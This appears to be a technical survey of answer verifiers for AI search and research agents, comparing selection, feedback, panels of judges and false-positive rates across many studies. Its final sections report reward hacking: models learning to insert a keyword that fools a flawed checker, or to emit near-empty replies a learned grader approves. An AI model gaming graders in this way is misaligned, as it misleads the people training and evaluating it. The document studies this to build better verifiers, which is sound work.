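| Benchmark | Best-of-N | One overall score | FineVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 97.6% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| DeepSearchQA | 87.9% | 86.1% | 89.0% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 78.8% | 74.2% | 80.3% |
| GAIA (search questions) | 82.8% | 87.9% | 89.7% |

FineVerify's selection accuracy of 99.2% is less remarkable than it looks, because always taking the first answer would already give about 81%. Dividing FineVerify's overall accuracy of 60.5% by 99.2% gives $c \approx 61\%$, or 122 of the 200 questions. FineVerify chose correctly on 121 of those 122, while a single run was right on 99.

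It also got 79 of the 200 questions wrong, and on 78 of those no run had found the answer, so a perfect verifier would have gotten only one more question right. For GPT-5-mini on this benchmark, better checking can add almost nothing, and further improvement requires better runs or more of them.

Extra runs help less than one might expect because questions differ so much in difficulty. If each run had a 49.5% chance of success on every question, four independent runs would find the answer to about 93% of the questions ($1 - 0.505^4$). The actual figure was 61%, so GPT-5-mini must solve some questions almost every time and others hardly ever.

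Choosing was much harder on the other three benchmarks, which use the live web instead of a fixed library. With GPT-5-mini, FineVerify answered 105 of their 364 questions incorrectly, and for 38 of these a correct candidate was in the pool. One reason is that a verifier can't always see the evidence. Zhao and colleagues describe a statistics page that shows one year's figures by default and keeps the same address when a visitor selects another year. The verifier saw only the default view and marked a true statement "not found".

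Wrong candidates can also pass most of the tests. In the hand-checked sample for Gemini 3 Flash, the five wrong candidates had 81% of their statements marked "supported". With about 13 statements per question, a typical wrong answer would fail only two or three. Human reviewers disagreed with six of the 148 marks in that sample, and in four of those six the verifier had wrongly marked a wrong candidate's statement as supported. One such error can decide the choice when a wrong candidate has failed only one test, but it matters little when the scores are far apart.

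### When no run has the answer

A method that only selects can't return an answer that no run proposed. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose among five runs on each of 89 computer tasks. All five runs succeeded on 50 tasks and none did on three, so the choice mattered on only 36. Their verifier inspected the files each run left and ran tests on them. It succeeded on 30 of the 36 tasks, compared with 24 when the same model only read and scored the record of each run. The scoring was somewhat generous because a task counted as a success if any of the runs tied for first place had worked, and a verifier that gives only a few different verdicts produces many ties.

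A model that writes a new answer can sometimes be right even when every candidate is wrong. Lee and colleagues describe cases in which AggAgent did this by combining evidence from several runs. One run might have found the list of rowers and another the obituary that mentions Chile, without either run connecting the two. When AggAgent used the stronger MiniMax-M2.5 to read the logs of GLM-4.7-Flash's runs on BrowseComp-Plus, its accuracy was higher than the share of questions that at least one of the eight runs had answered correctly. AggAgent can't search the web, so the extra correct answers came from evidence already in the logs or from what MiniMax had learned in training.

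Choosing among candidate answers also requires evidence to check them against. *Explore Before Committing*, a 2026 paper on search agents, points out that a verifier helps little with predicting future events. If the question is who will design the next bridge over a fjord, no page can yet confirm any candidate answer.

### The same model as agent and verifier

Zhao and colleagues used the same model to propose and check each answer. If GPT-5-mini misreads an obituary while searching, it may misread it the same way when checking the answer. The rule against relying on memory helps somewhat, but it doesn't stop a model from misunderstanding a page.

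A different model can be a worse judge of answers than the agent that produced them. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested agents on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Running each task four times instead of once raised the share of tasks with at least one correct run by about half, but the agents often failed to identify the correct run. GPT-5, as an outside judge, generally did worse than the agents judging their own work. Li and colleagues suggest that models find their own way of reasoning easier to assess.

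The self-judgement score counts only correct runs, so a model that approved everything it had written would get a perfect score. GPT-5 may have looked worse because it was stricter and sometimes rejected correct runs. The score doesn't show how many wrong runs each judge would have accepted.

Zeng and colleagues used GLM-4.5 to check answers from Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained specifically for long searches, because Tongyi was poor at checking answers itself. With 16 runs and weighted voting, the pair scored 69% on BrowseComp, compared with 43% for a single Tongyi run. GLM-4.5 alone scored at most 19% in a single run without prompts to keep searching. Some of the 26-point rise would have come from the extra runs under any reasonable method of choosing among the answers, but the result suggests that a model can check answers it would rarely have found.

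A direct test would keep the candidates fixed and change only the verifier. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini could check each other's answers. The live-web benchmarks would suit this test better than BrowseComp-Plus, where GPT-5-mini overlooked only one correct candidate, so another verifier could hardly do better.

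## Checking an answer and sending the agent back to work

When an answer fails the check, FineVerify starts another run without telling the agent what was wrong. Other systems pass that information on. For example, if the agent proposes Einar Vik and finds no evidence that he published chess problems, the verifier can reject Vik and tell the agent that the chess book is missing. The agent then searches again and proposes another answer, until the verifier accepts one or the budget runs out.

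After a rejection, the agent can continue from where it was or start again. *Traverse* (2026) describes an agent that continues. The agent lists the criteria for a correct answer before it searches, and its verifier names the unmet criteria and suggests where to look next. The agent resumes with a record of its earlier answers and why each one failed, so it could keep its list of Olympic rowers and move on to the next name. Starting again would lose the list, but it would also remove any mistaken assumption behind the first answer. An agent that continues after wrongly deciding the engineer was Swedish may keep searching Swedish pages, even after repeated rejections.

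### How DeepVerifier finds weak points

Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, built a verifier, DeepVerifier, around research agents' common mistakes. They first ran an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 90 research tasks, and it got about half of them wrong. Two annotators compared each failed run with a human solution and listed 555 errors, roughly a dozen per failed run. The researchers sorted these into five classes and 13 subclasses. The most common errors concerned sources, such as relying on the wrong page or on generic searches. Next came reasoning errors, such as drawing a conclusion too early. The other classes were misunderstanding the question, faulty actions and running out of steps. On average, only 63% of the errors one annotator listed overlapped with the other's, so the list probably isn't complete.

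A run's log averages 8.2 million tokens, too many for a model to read at once, so DeepVerifier summarises it step by step, noting each source and what the agent took from it. It then compares the summary with the known types of failure and flags suspicious behaviour. In Vik's case, it might flag that the agent saw "E. Vik" on a book cover and assumed the author was the engineer. Finally, it writes up to three yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the publisher's page describe the author as an engineer?", and pairs each with a source.

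A separate agent with web access looks up the answers. A judge model reads them together with the summary and the flagged behaviour, and scores the original answer from 1 (entirely incorrect) to 4 (entirely correct). A score of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection. The judge then writes a short reflection and up to three instructions for the next attempt, such as going back to the list of rowers and trying the next name. If the check has turned up the correct answer, the judge may suggest it, so some of the improvement after feedback can come from the verifier's own research.

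Limiting the check to three questions saves computation but leaves some claims untested. FineVerify tests every condition, whereas DeepVerifier tests only the claims that look risky. If the summary omits the step where the agent confused the two men, DeepVerifier's questions may not cover the author of the chess book.

### Removing the lookup or the small questions

To see which parts of the verifier mattered, Wan and colleagues tested three versions of it on answers to GAIA-Web, the GAIA tasks that require web browsing. One version couldn't look anything up, so the judge had to decide from the log and the flagged behaviour alone. Another could search the web but received the whole task instead of small questions.

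The paper uses "positive" for a rejection, so a wrong answer that the checker accepts is a false negative in the paper but a false positive in the sense used so far in this report. The published percentages are consistent with 90 answers, 42 of them wrong, which gives the following counts.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted (of 42) | Correct answers rejected (of 48) | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
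|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeepVerifier | 12 | 10 | 24% |
| Without lookup | 36 | 0 | 43% |
| Without small questions | 22 | 3 | 33% |

Without the lookup, the verifier rejected only 6 of the 42 wrong answers, though it never rejected a correct one. Of the answers it accepted, 43% were wrong, only slightly better than the 47% that would have been wrong if it had accepted everything. According to Wan and colleagues, the reduced versions caught obvious problems such as failed actions but often missed subtler errors of fact or reasoning. The version without small questions tended to solve the whole task again, which exposed it to the same mistakes as the original agent.

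The benefit of small questions is less clear than that of the lookup. Small questions helped the verifier catch ten more wrong answers but also made it reject seven more correct ones, so it judged 68 of the 90 answers correctly instead of 65. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what happens after a rejection, because the agent may give a rejected correct answer again on its next attempt, whereas accepting a wrong answer ends the search.

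### Gains and losses over repeated rounds

Wan and colleagues gave the agent up to ten rounds of feedback, stopping earlier if DeepVerifier accepted an answer. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy on all 165 GAIA tasks rose from about 52% to 59%, with a peak of 60.1% around the fourth round. Nearly all of the gain came from web tasks, where accuracy rose by 11 points, compared with 1.4 points on the remaining tasks, which involve files and reasoning. With GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, accuracy on all tasks rose from 29.5% to 31.9%.

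| Feedback rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xbench-DeepSearch | 41% | 42% | 47% | 41% | 45% | 44% |
| BrowseComp | 5% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% |

The paper's headline gains are calculated from the score in the best round, which a team could identify only by grading every round against the reference answers. The score after the last round is a fairer measure. It gives a gain of three points on xbench-DeepSearch, which is weak evidence of improvement because the score changed by six points between the second and third rounds.

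Scores can fall because the verifier sometimes rejects a correct answer and the agent then replaces it with a wrong one. Let $a$ be the agent's accuracy, and let $f$ and $n$ be the verifier's false positive and false negative rates. Of the wrong answers that the verifier rejects, the agent corrects a share $r$. Of the correct answers that it rejects, the agent loses a share $l$. One round of feedback then changes accuracy by

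$$(1-a)(1-f)\,r - a\,n\,l.$$

In the GAIA-Web test, DeepVerifier rejected 30 wrong answers and ten correct ones, so feedback would help as long as $r$ was more than a third of $l$. If a verifier with the same error rates checked 100 answers from an agent that is right 90% of the time, it would reject about seven wrong answers and 19 correct ones. Feedback would then help only if $r$ was more than 2.6 times $l$. A verifier that improves a weak agent could therefore make a strong one worse. This matters because current agents score around 90% on BrowseComp, not 5%. But a newer verifier would probably make fewer errors, and a strong agent might keep a correct answer even after the verifier rejects it.

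The formula also suggests why the gains level off. Early rounds fix the easier mistakes, so $r$ falls, but the verifier keeps rejecting some correct answers. Wan and colleagues found that corrections outnumbered losses at first but declined quickly, while losses continued from round to round.

An agent must also be able to use the feedback. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, barely improved after ten rounds of feedback. Wan and colleagues trained a version of it on a mix of ordinary agent runs and 4,646 examples taken from successful checks. That version gained 5.5 points from feedback and reached 32.2% on GAIA, while a version trained only on the ordinary runs gained 2.6 points.

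### Fresh starts and checks in training

When a run stalls or reaches its step limit, Marco DeepResearch, an eight-billion-parameter agent from Alibaba, discards everything except the question and its basic instructions and starts again. When it proposes an answer, the same model acts as the verifier, with the help of some fixed rules. The agent can then continue and propose other answers, within a limit of 600 tool calls. At the end, the verifier compares all the candidates and gives a final answer.

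*Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested the fresh starts with and without the verifier. The BrowseComp column covers a random sample of 200 questions.

| Set-up | BrowseComp | Chinese BrowseComp | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 17.3% | 29.3% | 61.2% | 75.0% |
| With fresh starts | 23.7% | 38.9% | 61.5% | 72.0% |
| With fresh starts and verifier | 32.3% | 47.1% | 69.9% | 82.0% |

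Fresh starts alone helped a lot on the two hardest benchmarks but did little or nothing on the others. Adding the verifier raised scores by 8 to 10 points on each of the four benchmarks. But it also let the agent collect more candidate answers and choose among them at the end, so some of this gain may come from having more answers. Comparing the results with a majority vote over the same candidates would show how much the checks contributed.

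Zhu and colleagues also built checks into the agent's training data. To write a question, one model starts with two or three facts about a chosen answer. A second model, the attacker, looks for someone else who fits them. If the facts were only that an engineer built a suspension bridge and taught in Chile, the attacker might find someone other than Lunde. A third model would then add a fact that excludes that person, perhaps the chess book, and the attacker would try again, for up to ten rounds. The attacker can miss people who fit, so a failed search doesn't prove that the question has only one answer.

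These checks made little difference to hard searches. With the same number of training questions, the checked set raised GAIA accuracy from 55.3% to 57.6% but lowered accuracy on the BrowseComp sample from 14.2% to 13.8%, a difference of about one question. Adding training runs in which a verifier checked both intermediate results and final answers raised GAIA accuracy to 62.8% but BrowseComp accuracy only to 14.5%. Nearly all of the benefit of checking on BrowseComp came from checks made while the finished agent was in use.

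### Checking single steps

Checking only the final answer can't prevent searches wasted on an earlier mistake. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), a report from the company MiroMind, describes MiroThinker-H1, which adds two verifiers to the company's MiroThinker-1.7 agent. The local verifier checks individual steps as the agent works and prompts it to try less obvious actions instead of repeatedly confirming its first guess. The global verifier collects the evidence for the whole answer. If there is too little, it has the agent fill the gap or try again, then selects the answer with the most complete evidence.

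The company tested the local verifier alone on 295 hard BrowseComp questions. MiroThinker-1.7 answered 32.1% of them correctly, and the version with the local verifier answered 58.5%. The average number of steps per question fell from 1,185 to 211, including retries.

The fall from an average of 1,185 steps to 211 probably came mostly from avoiding restarts. On BrowseComp, MiroThinker-1.7 can take up to 300 steps before it has to start again, and it can start again up to five times. An average of 1,185 steps is equivalent to about four full attempts, while 211 steps fit into one. Token use could have fallen much less, because a step with a check may use far more tokens than one without.

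The choice of questions probably exaggerates the gain. MiroMind picked these 295 because MiroThinker-1.7 often failed them. That leaves out most of the questions the baseline answered reliably, where a check could do harm but little good. If the baseline's 32.1% came from the same runs used to choose the questions, some of its failures would be bad luck, and a new run would tend to score higher. The selection could also inflate the baseline's step count, because failed runs tend to be long.

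An extreme example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly and attempts every question three times. It would fail about half the questions at least twice, and its average score on those questions would be about 25%. An identical agent would score about 50% on the same questions, an apparent gain of 25 points without any verifier. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the effect on MiroMind's result should be much smaller. Running both agents again on the chosen questions would remove the effect.

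Even if the whole gain is real, it amounts to about 78 extra correct answers. That would raise the score on all 1,266 BrowseComp questions by about six points if results on the other questions stayed the same. On the full benchmark, MiroThinker-1.7 scored 74.0% and the complete H1 scored 88.2%. The complete system had both verifiers and ran at four times its default compute budget, so that 14.2-point gain can't be credited to the local verifier. The report argues that the larger gain on the hard questions shows that step checks help most there, but the comparison is between two different systems. The gain on the full benchmark also couldn't exceed 26 points, because MiroThinker-1.7 already scored 74%.

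### Ruling out other answers

Accurate evidence for one answer can also fit another. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) splits a question into smaller ones and checks each answer before later searches rely on it. The evidence must both support the answer and distinguish it from plausible alternatives. Suppose the agent claims that an engineer named Einar Vik wrote a chess book. A cover with the name "E. Vik" supports the claim but doesn't rule out a schoolteacher with the same initial and surname. The verifier should reject the claim and tell the agent what is ambiguous.

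However, the verifier doesn't search for alternatives itself. It judges from the passages the agent supplies, so it may miss the problem if none of them mentions the schoolteacher. *FALCA* (2026) describes a more active check, in which a "falsifier" agent looks for evidence against a candidate before looking for evidence that supports it. The falsifier also has to distinguish a contradiction from missing evidence. If the candidate is a refusal, the falsifier searches for an answer that would prove the refusal wrong.

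Turali and colleagues tested their checks on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for every role. Accuracy was 57.3% without the checks and 73.3% with them. On 200 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several articles, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 79.5%. The version without checks also lacked the software rules that require a source for each claim, so these gains can't be attributed to the verifier alone. The checks also led to much more research, more than doubling the median amount of text sent to the model on BrowseComp-Plus, from about 453,000 to 1.04 million tokens per question.

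More retries did not always help. The researchers varied how many times the agent could try again after a failed check.

| Retries allowed | Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% |
| 2 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 73.3% |
| 10 | 66.0% |

The scores with two and five retries differ by only two questions. The drop of 11 questions at ten retries is probably not just luck, because three separate runs with five retries gave 110, 107 and 110 correct answers. The agent may use too many of its limited steps trying to pass the verifier's check on one small question and have too few left for the others.

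With five retries, the verifier accepted 101 answers to small questions after an earlier rejection. Of these, 40 were new answers and 37 were earlier answers with different sources. The other 24 were earlier answers with the same sources. The agent may have attached different passages to these, or the verifier may have given a different verdict on the same material. If the verifier is inconsistent in this way, retries also give wrong answers more chances to pass.

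The checks can also block a correct answer. In one run, the agent proposed the correct name, but the software rejected it because some of the required facts had no source attached. The search then ended without an accepted answer. As a fallback, the system prompted the model to answer from the documents it had already collected, and the model gave the correct name.

Such fallbacks supplied 40 of the system's 110 correct answers and were right in 67% of the 60 cases where they were used. Answers that passed the checks were right more often, in 70 of about 86 cases (81%), but nearly one in five was still wrong. Harder questions may have ended in the fallback more often, which would explain part of the difference.

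### Detecting an error and repairing it

The studies of research agents mostly report final accuracy, which doesn't show whether a failure came from a missed error or a failed repair. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, a study of terminal agents, which complete computer tasks by typing commands. They had ten agents attempt each of 89 tasks three times. Three judge models located the first complete solution in each run. The researchers then recreated the computer's state at that moment and applied the benchmark's official test to find out whether the solution was correct when the agent began to check it.

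The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. But the checks detected only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of the errors they detected. Just 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct.

This pattern is partly due to the low base rate. Only 31.9% of the first solutions were correct, so even if the agents had rejected solutions at random, about two thirds of the rejected ones would have been wrong. The low base rate also helps explain why so many of the solutions that passed were wrong, even though the agents rejected only about 10% of the correct ones.

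| Agent | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Average of ten agents | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

GPT-5.5 detected a smaller share of its errors than the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B but repaired three times as large a share of those it found. The other agents broadly followed the same pattern. A likely explanation is that strong agents make fewer obvious mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to detect. Across the ten agents, repair rate and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98. Better repair may not have caused the higher accuracy, because an agent that is good at the tasks will also tend to be good at repairing its solutions.

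The detection rate covers only the first round of checks. The agents' accuracy rose by 25 points on average between the first solution and the last. Fixing the errors detected in that round accounts for about 18 or 19 of those points, so the agents must have fixed some of the missed errors later.

Research agents may find errors harder to detect. A terminal agent can run its program and see it fail, whereas a research agent that has chosen Vik gets no error message and simply finds no evidence about the chess book. But a research question usually states the conditions its answer must meet, while a terminal agent's solution can fail hidden tests in ways that are hard to anticipate.

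Luo and colleagues also trained small models to get better at checking and repairing their own work. The small model produced a first solution, and a stronger model then took over to check it and fix any errors. The small model learned only from the stronger model's checks and fixes. This raised the accuracy of three Qwen models by 10 to 17 points, compared with 1 to 9 points when they learned from the stronger model's complete runs on the same tasks. Marco's training runs came entirely from stronger models, so its examples of checking dealt with those models' mistakes rather than its own. That may be one reason the examples helped so little on BrowseComp.

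## What false positives do to selection and training

A wrong answer that passes a verifier's check usually goes to the user. A grader that accepts a wrong answer during training rewards the agent for giving it.

### Wrong answers among the accepted ones

Suppose a verifier never rejects a correct answer. With base rate $\alpha$ and false positive rate $\varepsilon$, the correct answers it accepts make up a share $\alpha$ of the total and the wrong ones a share $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon$, so the earlier formula simplifies to

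$$\text{share of accepted answers that are wrong} = \frac{(1-\alpha)\varepsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones, and it checks 10,000 answers. If half of them are correct, it accepts 5,000 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, so about 2% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If only 1% are correct, it accepts 100 correct answers and 198 wrong ones, so about 66% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

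A team can use the formula to calculate how low a verifier's false positive rate must be. If wrong answers must stay below 5% of those accepted, a rate of about 5% is enough when half the answers are correct. When 1% are correct, the rate has to be about 0.05%, which means accepting one in 1,900 wrong answers. Few teams could confirm a rate that low, since the largest human check of graders on search answers, for EvoBrowseComp, covered only 800 answers.

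### Answers accepted after many attempts

Some systems rerun the agent until the verifier accepts an answer. An answer accepted on the tenth attempt deserves less trust than one accepted on the first, because questions differ in difficulty and repeated rejections are evidence that this question is hard. The two answers would deserve equal trust if every attempt at every question had the same chance of success.

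Suppose the agent is right 50% of the time on half the questions and 1% of the time on the rest, and the verifier again accepts 2% of wrong answers. Most answers accepted on the first attempt are to easy questions. By the tenth attempt, the system has already accepted an answer to nearly every easy question, so almost all the answers it still accepts are to hard ones.

| First accepted on attempt | From hard questions | Wrong |
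|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 47% | 32% |
| 10 | 96% | 64% |

A larger budget doesn't help with the hard half of the questions. The verifier eventually accepts an answer to each of them, and two out of three accepted answers are wrong. Real benchmarks seem to contain a similar mixture of easier and harder questions. GPT-5-mini's four runs on BrowseComp-Plus found far fewer answers than they would have if all the questions were equally difficult.

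In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in mathematics. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted a solution. They then had human experts and two language models recheck a random sample of the accepted solutions. The table gives the share of these solutions that the experts and each model judged wrong.

| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
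|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

All three judges found the same trend, but the models found only a quarter to a half as many wrong solutions as the experts. A team that used another model to audit its accepted answers could therefore see that late answers are worse but still badly underestimate how many are wrong.

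The experts' 28% is surprisingly high after only two attempts. Rao and colleagues are concerned with "lucky guesses", in which broken logic leads to the right answer, so the experts may have marked some answers wrong that would count as correct on a search benchmark.

Their explanation of the trend treats a problem first solved on attempt $N$ as one where the verifier accepts a share $1/N$ of all attempts. If $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon = 1/N$, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is

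$$\frac{\varepsilon(N-1)}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

This gets the direction right but exaggerates the increase. The figure would double between two attempts and three, whereas the experts' figure rose only from 28% to 35% between two attempts and three or four. A problem solved on the second attempt may be an easy one that the model failed once by bad luck.

A search system can use this pattern with little extra work by storing the attempt number with each accepted answer. It could then require stronger evidence for an answer that passed on the eighth attempt than for one that passed on the first.

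### Runs that agree on a mistake

Agreement between runs of the same model protects less against false positives than it would if their errors were independent, because the runs search the same web and tend to misread the same pages. If ten runs each had an independent 40% chance of being wrong, all ten would be wrong on about one question in 10,000. But suppose a popular page about Halsvik Bridge gives its total length, 540 metres, under the heading "span". All ten runs might report 540 metres as the span, and a vote would return that wrong answer.

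In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 ten times on each task in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, law and consulting, and compared the results claim by claim. When all ten runs agreed on a value, it was incorrect under the benchmark's grading criteria 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one run had the correct value in 74% of cases, but the most common value was correct in only 47%.

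The tasks were hard (a single run scored 35.8%), so shared errors were probably common. They may be less common on search questions with one short answer. Selection by VeriHarness scored 6.1 points above the average run on tasks where the ten runs gave different answers, but only 0.6 points above it where they gave the same answer.

VeriHarness uses the same model to produce the runs and to check them, and it splits the checking into two parts. One part looks up evidence to settle claims on which the runs disagree. The other looks for evidence against the claims they share and for requirements that all of them missed. The system then picks the best run and corrects it. Across five benchmarks, Opus averaged 49.6% with a single run, 54.3% with only the first part, 52.6% with only the second, and 56.1% with both.

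The second part never overturned a claim that every run had right, at least on APEX-Agents. But it missed many errors that the runs shared. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked an intermediate result that was correct, and the mistake was in a later step. In the bridge example, a verifier might confirm that the page gives 540 metres without checking what the number measures. When Zhang, Han and colleagues let the system write new checking instructions from its failures, it added a rule that a recalculation matching the runs does not count as confirmation.

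### Panels of judges

A team that distrusts one judge may ask several and take a vote, which helps more when the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

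For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. It averaged 0.391. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, their average vote varies as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. For nine judges this gives $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.2$. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

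All nine judges chose the same label for 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts. The judges' vote beat the best single judge only in the main test, by 0.2 points.

| Task | Vote of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
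| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better reply (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The comparison slightly favors the single best judge, because a team has to label some answers by hand to find out which judge is best. Many of the sentence pairs are also ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

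Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Established ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* adds that methods that assume independence can produce wrong verdicts with high confidence. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites Kohli's figure of two effective votes. It also cites a more hopeful result, in which a method that models the judges' shared errors beat majority voting on most benchmarks.

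Suppose two judges each accept 2% of wrong answers and all the correct ones, and a team counts an answer as correct only if both accept it. Independent judges would both accept a wrong answer $0.02^2 = 0.04\%$ of the time. If their errors on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.391, the rate is

$$0.02^2 + 0.391 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 \approx 0.8\%,$$

or twenty times as high. With a base rate of 1%, one judge leaves 66% of the accepted answers wrong. A second, independent judge would cut this to 4%, but a second judge with correlated errors cuts it only to 44%.

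Judges that compare short answers with a reference may be more or less alike than those in Kohli's tests. Either way, disagreement within a panel can help identify doubtful cases, as it did in Moon's study of refusals. In Kohli's main test, the panel's vote was wrong on 36.9% of disputed pairs, about four times as often as on unanimous pairs.

### Random errors in a training reward

Laboratories also use verdicts to train agents. In a common method, the agent writes several replies to the same question and a grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

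If the grader's errors are random, a correct reply receives an average reward of $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one receives $\rho^+$. The difference is $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, the same $J$ that shrinks the gaps between benchmark scores. Subtracting the group's average removes any reward that all replies share, so only this difference guides the training. With $J = 0.93$, the model learns slightly more slowly than with a perfect grader. If $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, training makes it more likely to give wrong answers.

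Low base rates do much less harm in training than in selection. If 1% of replies are correct and the checker accepts 2% of the wrong ones, two thirds of the rewarded replies are wrong. But training still favours the correct reply, because it is always rewarded and any particular wrong reply rarely is.

Experiments mostly support this account. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.4. So $J$ can't fully explain the results, even when the errors are random.

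False positives also seem to do more damage than false negatives at the same $J$. In a coding experiment by Rad and colleagues (2026), the model scored 20.8 without errors. At $J = 0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Errors that slow training can also lower the final score if training stops after a fixed number of steps. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

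### False positives that a model can learn to trigger

Model graders' errors are rarely purely random. If a grader accepts wrong answers that have a certain feature, and the agent can reliably produce that feature, training will reward it. The false positive rate then rises during training, so a rate measured beforehand is a poor predictor of the outcome.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums with several decimal numbers, where a program can always tell which answers are right. They deliberately built flawed checkers, including one that accepted any reply containing a certain word. The model learned a style of writing that included the word but replaced the arithmetic, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker accepted a different word, which the model could add to a properly worked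 solution, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

A third checker accepted answers that were close to the right number. By about step 50 of training, it was accepting almost every wrong answer. Nearly all replies then earned the same reward, so rewards barely differed from the group's average and learning stalled. A grader that accepts rounded numbers too readily could stall a search agent's training in a similar way.

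False negatives were usually less harmful in these tests, because the model learned to avoid them. When a checker rejected correct answers written in English, the model started answering in Chinese.

A model can also learn to exploit such weaknesses in a grader that nobody has tampered with. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a small model to compare mathematical answers with references. On a fixed set of examples, the training raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%. They then used it to reward another model. After about 450 steps, the rewards rose sharply, but regrading a sample with GPT-4o showed no such improvement and later a steep decline. The model being trained had learned to produce near-empty or meaningless replies that the grader approved.

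Agreement between a model's own replies can also fail as a reward. Some researchers treat the most common answer as correct and reward every reply that matches it. Gupta and Joshi report that this works surprisingly well at first. In one study, 92% of the rewards were correct at the start, even though only 37% of the majority answers were. Most wrong replies did not match the wrong majority answer, so they rightly earned nothing. But as training makes the replies more alike, more of them share the same mistake. In another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

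### A case without measurable harm

Persistent false positives don't always ruin training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 programming tasks, differing only in the tests used for reward. One version was rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through. The other was rewarded for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang repeated each version five times.

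The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the two versions differed by only 0.2 points, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely. Two other small models gave similar results. The weak tests did reward bad work, since nearly half of the 2,821 false positives that Zhang examined were programs with real bugs. But the share of false positives didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes.

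A plausible reason is that each task had its own weak spots, so there was no general trick to learn. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this idea on a tiny model that learned to multiply single digits. For each of 64 questions, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. This kept the number of checker errors constant while the researchers varied only how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

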